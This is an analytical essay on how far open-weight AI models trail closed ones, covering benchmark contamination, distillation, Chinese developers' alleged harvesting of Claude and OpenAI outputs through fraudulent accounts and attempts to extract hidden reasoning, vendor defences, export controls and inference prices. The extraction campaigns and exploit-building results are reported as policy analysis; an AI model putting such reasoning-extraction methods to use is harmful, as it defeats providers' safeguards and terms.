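| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, whole attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Varies | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Best available | Varies | About 7 |
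| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Fitted trend | Fitted trend | 4.4 |

### What makes the lag look shorter or longer than it is

Tuning to the tests probably causes the largest error. A developer can accidentally leave a benchmark's questions in its training data, or can keep adjusting a model until its score goes up. Either makes the score overstate how well the model does on unpublished tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine benchmarks with public questions to eight with private ones. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each threshold. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed 4.3 months later.

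Across about 110 such measurements, open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a private test that requires rewriting a program in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 78 percent.

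Some of the extra lag measured on private tests may not be real. Testers often avoid Chinese companies' own services to keep the questions private, and run the open models through other providers, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI paid for one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems, which could have helped its own models. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. All three would lengthen the measured lag, but nobody has worked out by how much. The true lag is probably between the public and private results, and I think it is closer to the private ones for tasks that no benchmark covers.

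Closed models that companies keep private have the opposite effect, making the measured gap smaller than the real one. Raschka counts only from the day a closed model is publicly available, and adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and the leading companies do not always release their best ones. To estimate how far it trails OpenAI or Anthropic, a rival would therefore need to add the months they keep a model private.

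Open-weight developers also hold models back. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 before it published the weights, and Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios. The lag that matters for denial ends when the weights become public, but news reports often use the launch date instead.

The tests also change, which makes gaps measured at different times hard to compare. Mozilla's September report put the top of the Artificial Analysis index at about 63, with the best open model only three points behind. Artificial Analysis then switched to a different set of tests, and Tom's Hardware found Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest closed models, at 53. In late November Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. The gap grew from three points to 18 in under three months partly because Fable 5.2 was a much better model, and partly because the new set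 includes tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up.

Raschka avoids this by keeping the same tests. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because an old test may be too easy to separate the newest models or may leave out what people now use them for. They compare models era by era instead. They also think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, unlike DeepSeek-R1, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

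The estimates for Kimi K3 show how much these choices matter. On its launch benchmarks it looked level with closed models released 7 to 49 days earlier, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which goes on to question the comparison. Raschka's index put it 95 days behind, and the joint British and American test found a wide gap in hacking. Long, poorly defined jobs are harder to score, and *How far behind are open models?* suggests that open models may be further behind on them because the big closed companies have more customers, more feedback from real use and less need to show off benchmark scores. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper says its data don't show it.

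### Whether the lag is changing

Researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking, as well as how large it is. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. CAISI also found a widening gap between American and Chinese models, but The Decoder pointed out that this gap had stayed about the same on the Artificial Analysis index.

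Closed models led open ones on leading benchmarks by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 that August and almost nothing in February 2025, but the lead then grew back to 3.3, according to a July report by Mozilla covered in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. On WeirdML, which tests unusual machine learning problems, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had still not matched o1's September 2024 advance 11 months later, even though they had nearly caught up on the popular benchmarks during that time.

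Extrapolating such trends has worked badly. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line through the lag on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. He meant this partly as a joke. When he repeated the exercise for 18 benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months for the whole period. The lag Raschka published on 3 December was 93 days, although on a different version of the index.

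Extrapolating Mozilla's figures would be the same mistake. Mozilla estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in the second half of 2027. But to beat every closed model, an open model's developer would have to find new abilities instead of following others, and a fitted trend doesn't show that anyone is about to do that and then release the model's weights.

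In late November 2026 the press began to report that the lag might grow to nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* started from a Mozilla estimate of three to six months and argued that the lag would grow because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies had made distillation harder. Reuters had reported that Z.ai was delaying releases for lack of chips. All of this is plausible, but the nine-month figure is a journalist's projection with no calculation behind it, and the lag Raschka measured six days later was a third as long.

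Raschka's figure doesn't refute the estimate either, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the new rule on rented chips took effect. The next few releases will test the estimate better. If nobody publishes a better open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro will be nine months behind at the start of June 2027.

### Models that run on a home computer

The lags given so far apply only to users with enough hardware to run the best open model, which few people have. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take 49 cards. Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more data-centre chips, and the developers of vLLM, a common program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s.

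The best models that fit on consumer hardware trail further behind. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. That is faster than the couple of years Toner had in mind for abilities to move from world-class clusters to laptops.

The 2026 figures give the gap in index points rather than months, and it is large. In September, when the top score on the Artificial Analysis index was about 63, Mozilla put the best open model that fits on one server at 52.6 and the best that fits on one chip at 40. Even that one chip may be a data-centre product, since Inkling-Small, a single-chip model from the American company Thinking Machines, needs 180 gigabytes of memory. In November, two of the leading smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, each scored 20 on the revised index, compared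 with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for the best closed model, according to Tom's Hardware.

Someone limited to a home computer should expect to wait perhaps a year for an ability that someone with a rented server gets in four to eight months. The difference matters most for attackers who fear that a cloud company will notice them, and much less for a company or a government, which can rent or buy a server without attracting attention.

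### What a few months are worth

A lag in months turns into a difference in ability only through the speed of progress. METR's measure makes the conversion simple. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *d* months, and open models are *L* months behind, then

open model's task length = closed model's task length × 2^(−L/d)

The length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. An open model that trails by four months, or one doubling, can therefore do tasks half as long as the closed model can. At nine months, or two and a quarter doublings, it can do tasks about a fifth as long. Mozilla estimated that closed models could complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours in the autumn of 2026, so the table uses ten hours. It also shows the results for Mozilla's slower doubling time of 5.5 months.

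| Lag | Open model's task length, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.9 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 4 months | 5.0 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 6 months | 3.5 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 9 months | 2.1 hours | 3.2 hours |

When AI progress is faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. An open model four months behind the leader can complete tasks 60 percent as long as the leader's at the slower rate of progress, and 50 percent as long at the faster one. If progress sped up further, a rival that kept the lag constant would still fall further behind in ability.

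A model that can handle tasks only half as long can still be more than half as useful, because a programmer can split a ten-hour job into two five-hour pieces, check the first and then hand over the second. The shorter task length matters more when nobody is there to split the job, or when the pieces depend on each other, as in AISI's 32-step attack.

The lag determines only when open models gain a given ability. Under the same assumptions, an open model that is nine months behind will be able to do ten-hour tasks in nine months, whatever closed models can do by then. It may also be dangerous long before it catches up. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release.

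## What keeps the lag short

The developers of the best open-weight models can read published research, hire people who know the leaders' methods, and train on answers collected from the leaders' models. The measured lag of a few months shows how fast they catch up when all these routes are open, so it does not by itself prove that denial fails. A government can close some of the routes more easily than others. The developers also choose to release their models, which matters far more to a criminal group than to the developers' own government.

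### Copying methods and hiring people

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The smaller companies can keep up only if something helps them more than it helps the leaders. A new technique that makes everyone's training three times as efficient would leave a tenfold difference in computing unchanged.

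The smaller companies probably don't have an advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage of chips pushes them to find more efficient ones, and DeepSeek has found several, but testing new methods takes a lot of computing. The American companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

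Copying a model is easier than inventing one, partly because the leader has already shown that it can be done. After Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, its protein-structure program, a small academic team built a similar program in about seven months from a rough description of the design. The team's program scored 80 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Cloutier and colleagues see a repeating cycle: one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes.

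People take methods with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions between China and the United States, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Chinese developers also learn much from each other. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes how they build on one another's published models. Lambert, who works on the Olmo open models, thinks American companies, whose staff exchange secrets informally, cannot match this. He also reports in his newsletter, Interconnects, that followers save money by waiting. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training data and for the simulated tasks on which models practise, and followers buy them later at a steep discount.

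Epoch doubts that any of this makes up for having a tenth of the computing power. A company that knew a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the rival would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to experiment.

Governments can do little about this route, because US export rules exempt published research and companies already guard what they can.

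### What distillation transfers

In distillation, the developer of a weaker model, the *student*, sends many tasks to a stronger one, the *teacher*, and trains the student to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece, much as in pre-training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation, such as a company making a small version of its own model, from adversarial distillation, which a competitor does without permission.

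Learning from a teacher model is efficient because its examples are good. In reinforcement learning, most of a model's early attempts at a hard skill fail, whereas a teacher supplies successful examples from the start. The teacher can also write new practice tasks or grade the student's work, which would otherwise require expensive human experts.

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student model learned from the probabilities that the teacher model gave to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model do not get those probabilities, so Lambert prefers to call the current practice training on synthetic data (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects, February 2026).

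Distillation from DeepSeek's R1 made Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models much better at reasoning. They trained on about 800,000 of R1's answers, or some four billion tokens, which is less than a three-thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. However, the Qwen models had already been pre-trained, and distillation did not replace that step. The table gives their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

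| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 percent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME. Distillation can therefore save a developer far more on one narrow skill than on general capability. Epoch estimates a several-fold saving for broad ability, which is probably not enough to close a tenfold gap, and acknowledges that the evidence is patchy. One of its better examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Because distillation was only one reason for that result, Epoch treats sixfold as an upper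 limit on the saving from distillation.

Distillation transfers some things badly. Small student models lose facts, and they may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere. Lambert adds that training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons that take research to work out. A company can also keep its strongest model off the market, leaving competitors to learn from the second best.

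Reinforcement learning is the most important limit on distillation because the student model must train on its own attempts, which another model's output cannot replace. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, so as this kind of training grows, a follower gains less from the leader's output and needs more chips of its own. In early 2026, Lambert thought distillation was becoming less relevant for this reason.

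Epoch also thinks distillation mainly helps companies catch up, not overtake. Lambert is less sure, since Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly thanks to good distillation from Opus. But Anthropic could use unreleased versions of its own model as the teacher, which outsiders can't do.

### How much Chinese developers took

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek held 150,000 of the exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic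 to it within a day.

Lambert tried to estimate how much this data could help a model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the total is 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar set of training examples for Olmo 3. He concluded that this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training, but DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. He did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, and he repeated in August, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, that it was not the major reason they keep up.

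Anthropic makes a much stronger claim, that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. It says people wrongly take this progress as evidence that export controls do not work. It adds that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, which is a further reason to restrict them. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported the controls, while Lambert is a prominent advocate of open models.

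Chip controls only partly limit distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. The student still needs chips to train, but the teacher's answers come from American data centres. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing, because a company that cannot buy enough chips can buy answers produced on someone else's. To that extent, chip controls are less effective wherever the target can still use the best models as a service.

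#### Kimi K3

The argument became a diplomatic dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot denied it. China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

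The dates leave some room for doubt. The government's June order took Fable 5 offline, and the Commerce Department lifted it only 16 days before Kimi K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 before the order or in the final stage of training, but this wasn't a long campaign of the kind Anthropic described in February. In August, researchers at the University of Tübingen and elsewhere reported that Kimi K3's reasoning on some questions closely resembled that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though a DeepSeek model's did not resemble Claude's. They cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*.

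OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to about 16,000 attempts in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Those attempts peaked on 24 and 25 July, a week after Kimi K3 came out, and OpenAI did not say how many succeeded, so they explain little about that model. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests on to Claude in ten days. People at Moonshot seem very likely to have used American models in ways the owners forbid, but how much this improved Kimi K3 is still unknown.

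#### Whether companies can stop it

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. The defences mostly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which is especially valuable for training. Anthropic says its filter blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and turned away significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

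OpenAI made a similar announcement in November. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own tests, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning 54 percent of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger safeguards.

OpenAI also tested how much the hidden reasoning helps a thief. It trained two copies of a student model on programming and defensive security tasks. One saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a customer sees, such as the answers and a summary of the reasoning. The copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better at smaller budgets, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI still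 thinks the results suggest that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking ability. But they also suggest that a thief can get much of the benefit from ordinary answers, which a company can't hide from paying customers.

Lambert thinks companies can make distillation harder but can't stop it while they sell access to their best models through an open interface, and he doubts any leading company will give up that business. He expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect.

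### Why companies give weights away

Publishing a model lets competitors host it and undercut the company that paid to train it. Chinese companies have accepted this because openness made up for their late start by winning them trust, customers abroad and a recognised brand, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). Outside developers also build products on a published model, which makes them more likely to use the next one. In a 2024 essay, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg gave other reasons for publishing models, including privacy for users, outside scrutiny of the models' safety, and free improvements from everyone who works on them.

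These reasons depend on a company's position. A company that no longer needs to win attention may prefer the revenue from closed models. Several companies have changed their minds. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. By April 2026, Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed at first and offer open versions "eventually".

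Safety work can also delay a release. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks in August to finish security checks and strengthen its safeguards, and that it planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Once the weights are public, however, Z.ai cannot enforce that limit on people who run the model themselves.

Very few companies decide how long the lag is. If the Chinese companies had kept their weights private, the best open model in December 2026 would have been American, and the lag on Raschka's index would have been nearly twice as long, even though what anyone could build would have been the same.

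### China's draft export catalogue

China's government has begun to take part in that decision. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model passed any one of three thresholds.

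| Threshold | Chinese models that passed it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | None (the largest used about 2 × 10^25) |
| At least two trillion parameters (weights) | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and one other Qwen model |
| Among the world's top ten at the time of export | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

The operations threshold matches the one in the United States' 2025 control on model weights, and for now it covers nobody in China. The parameter threshold covers more because many Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which have many parameters for the computing used to train them. It will soon cover many others, since Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The top-ten test is the vaguest.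 ChinaTalk notes that a high rank on a single measure, such as safety, training efficiency or how often customers call the model, could be enough.

On paper, the draft mostly exempts open models. It does not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. For new open-source work, the ministry promises automatic licences, which would allow an export once the company had registered it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or online service, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export.

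The exemption covers models that are already public, such as the one Moonshot published last summer. A model Moonshot publishes next summer is not public until its release, so the release itself may need the automatic licence, and Beijing could later grant that licence selectively. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to rush out large models before the rule is final.

The ministry makes a nonproliferation argument. It says it wants to keep dangerous tools, such as AI that writes and disguises malicious code, away from criminals and other non-state groups, and the draft would ban exports of some of these tools outright. ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. In recent years, the catalogue has served as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries.

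The public consultation closed on 15 November. Akin wrote five days later that both the technologies and the activities covered were still unsettled. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. One part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Registration has not stopped releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, but it gives the ministry a record on which to base a stricter rule.

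Companies abroad that run Chinese models on their own machines have the most to lose from China's proposed AI export controls. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists uncertainty for Indian businesses over future releases, deployment and commercial use.

### The American dispute over Chinese weights

Policymakers in Washington are debating whether to punish Chinese developers, restrict their models, or compete with them. The Trump administration chose to punish developers in July 2026, when it made accusations against Moonshot and defended open models in the same week. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that treating developers separately from open models could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting the open models that American businesses use.

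The main proposal is to use the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled American goods or technology without a licence. An article in Just Security recommends this as part of a planned escalation that would include financial sanctions, because the companies' technical defences have not been enough. Congress has considered a narrower measure, a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish unauthorised distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in April, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

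An Entity List entry would make it harder for Moonshot to get American technology for its next model. It would not take back Kimi K3 or, by itself, stop an American company from running it. How well a listing deters distillation also depends on proof of who distilled what, and the public evidence on Kimi K3 is thin. A listing would have more effect if Moonshot relied heavily on American suppliers and could not easily get chips elsewhere.

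Opponents worry that action against distillation would spread to open models in general. The industry letter of 24 July argued that defenders need strong models they can run themselves. Zuckerberg defended distillation as part of how open source works and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft. The leading American companies also have a commercial motive. A critic quoted in Axios's *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said their chief executives would hardly lobby against open models unless they feared the competition.

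All these parties have something to gain, but the worry has a practical basis. American university groups and small companies also use distillation to improve their models, and a broad ban would be much easier to enforce against them than against a lab in Beijing.

If American companies published models as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would stay short even after China stopped publishing. Supporters of American open releases want to give the world an alternative to Chinese models, so that businesses that depend on open weights could switch if Beijing stopped the supply or Washington banned them. American developers would also decide what safeguards the models shipped with, though users could remove them. These are good reasons to expect open releases to increase American influence, but they do little to support the releases as nonproliferation policy.

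### How far the lag could grow

Blocking distillation would lengthen the lag by an amount that depends on how much computing distillation saves, which is disputed. Suppose it cuts the computing a follower needs to a third, in line with Epoch's "several-fold", and other improvements cut the cost of a given ability 6-fold a year. Without distillation, a follower with a fixed budget would wait ln(3)/ln(6) years longer, or about seven months, which would roughly double most of the measured lags. If distillation saves only a quarter of the computing, which is closer to Lambert's view, the extra wait is about two months.

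Both figures assume perfect defences and a follower that can't get more chips, although Chinese companies can rent or smuggle some. It should become clear over the next year which estimate is closer, because the new defences date from the autumn of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and was only 64 days behind, but Moonshot would have gathered much of the model's training data before the announcement.

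A decision to stop publishing models would have a faster and larger effect. Beijing could bring this about by refusing licences, and Washington could do so by threatening sanctions to make publication less attractive, but neither could recall the models already published.

The lag would also become a worse guide to competition between states. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek kept their best models private, the published lag could grow from three months to a year while Chinese companies stayed as close to the frontier as before. American officials might take the longer lag as a sign that the chip controls had started to work.

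## What falling prices for using AI show

Prices are the easiest of the three signs of commoditization to follow, because most providers publish them. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Low prices alone don't make denial futile, because a seller can charge very little and still refuse particular customers. The best models have also become more expensive to use, while older ones have become cheaper.

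### What goes into a price per token

A provider pays for its chips even when they are idle, so its cost per token depends on how many tokens they produce in each hour it pays for. A server of eight chips rented at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for training V3, costs $16 an hour. If it produces 10,000 tokens a second across all customers, that is 36 million tokens an hour, at about $0.44 per million. If it is idle half the time, each token costs twice as much.

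Electricity is a small part of that cost. Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s would need about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, or roughly 12 cents an hour per chip at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Model size matters more, because chips running larger models read and multiply more weights for each token. Mixture-of-experts designs and better software keep this cost down. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had cut its serving costs by 20 percent, partly because its model GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the low-level code that does the arithmetic (Willison 2026).

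Output tokens cost more than input tokens because a model writes its answer one token at a time but can read the question in parallel. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested models as data agents, programs that work through a data-analysis task in many steps. In October 2026, the cheapest of these models charged $0.06 for a million input tokens and the dearest $10, while a million output tokens cost between $0.40 and $50.

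Whatever the customer pays above these costs is the seller's margin. Only the developer, or a partner it chooses, can sell a closed model, so it can charge as much as customers will pay. Any company with servers can sell an open-weight model, so if one host charges much more than the computing costs, another can undercut it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites this competition as a main reason why Chinese models are cheap. A July 2026 Economist article, republished by the Hindustan Times, reported that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. The outside host did not have to recover the cost of training the model.

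Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used this difference to work out why prices fall. They assumed that open-weight models sell for little more than the cost of the hardware, so a fall in their price mostly reflects technical progress. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they estimated that better models and software cut prices about 3-fold a year. Prices of closed models fell somewhat faster, which they attributed to shrinking margins. The method would mislead if hosts were selling at a loss to win customers, which outsiders usually can't determine.

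### How fast prices have fallen

Estimates of how fast the price of a given AI ability falls range from less than 2-fold to 50-fold a year. The 50-fold figure comes from Epoch AI, which picked scores on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on the GPQA science questions, and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. Based on lines fitted to these prices, they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Using only data from January 2024 onwards, the median was 200-fold.

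The fastest of these rates are based on very little data. The 900-fold rate appears to be for GPT-4o's score on GPQA, where the line is fitted to four models over seven months. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and that December the small model Phi 4 matched its score for $0.12. The price fell 62-fold in seven months, and the fitted line extends that trend to a whole year. Epoch also left out reasoning models, because they use so many tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading.

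Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by their price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. These rates cover only models that offered the best score for the money when they came out. Among all models, the cost fell nearly half as fast. The programming result is the weakest because it rests on 21 prices.

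In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman, Epoch switched to counting all the tokens used. The cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA for an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, reached it for $0.0004. The cost falls fastest when an ability is new, by about 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up, but they did not test this.

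Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a much lower figure using a different measure. Zhu put 782 models on one capability scale and estimated the price per token of an average model at a given capability each month. From January 2025 to July 2026 that price fell about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold. Sellers hardly changed the list prices of existing models. The price fell because new models were more capable but cost about the same as the ones they surpassed. It did not fall from January to July 2026, although OpenAI made a large cut at the end of that period.

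| Source | What the researchers tracked | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest price per token at a given score | To February 2025 | 50-fold (9 to 900) |
| Epoch's 2026 study, in Pplware | Cheapest cost per question at a given score | From 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
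| Zhu | Average price per token at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026, which is about 3-fold a year.

Someone trying to evade a control will look for the cheapest model that can do a particular task, so the first three rows of the table are more relevant to this question than Zhu's average. But those rows depend more on a few benchmarks, and if a developer tunes a cheap model to a benchmark, the price of real ability can seem to fall faster than it does. Zhu checked nine benchmarks for signs that newer models had trained on the questions and found possible signs in six. A price fall of roughly 5-fold to 13-fold a year is a reasonable working range.

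### Price per token and price per task

A customer pays the price per token times the number of tokens the job takes. GPT-5.4 launched in March 2026 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna to $0.20 and $1.20. Luna on its highest setting and GPT-5.4 on its very high setting both scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Latent Space. So the price per token at this level of ability fell by a factor of 12.5 in about four months.

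Suppose a company asks a model for a short report in March, and the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000. This example uses real prices but invented token counts.

| Date and model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, GPT-5.4 | 100,000 | 20,000 | $0.55 |
| August, Luna, same number of tokens | 100,000 | 20,000 | $0.04 |
| August, Luna, five times as many | 500,000 | 100,000 | $0.22 |
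| August, Luna, twenty times as many | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | $0.88 |

Luna may need more tokens than GPT-5.4 to do the same work. In the third row it does, and the report still costs less than half as much. In the last row, the company responds to the lower price by asking for a much longer report with more checking, and its bill rises 60 percent even though the price per token has fallen 92 percent.

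Frontier use looks like the last row of the table. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models through a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. About half of the improvement in GPQA scores was associated with higher spending per question. Redwood Research argues that costs per task have risen because models now finish longer tasks. It estimates that, on the longest tasks they complete half the time, frontier models cost roughly 3 percent of what a human would, and that this share has not grown.

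Nobody has a good measure of whether the average price per completed task is falling. Zhu published a result on this in August 2026 and withdrew it in November because the token counts came from a single measurement that summer and could not show how use had changed. The uncertainty ranges included both rises and falls in price.

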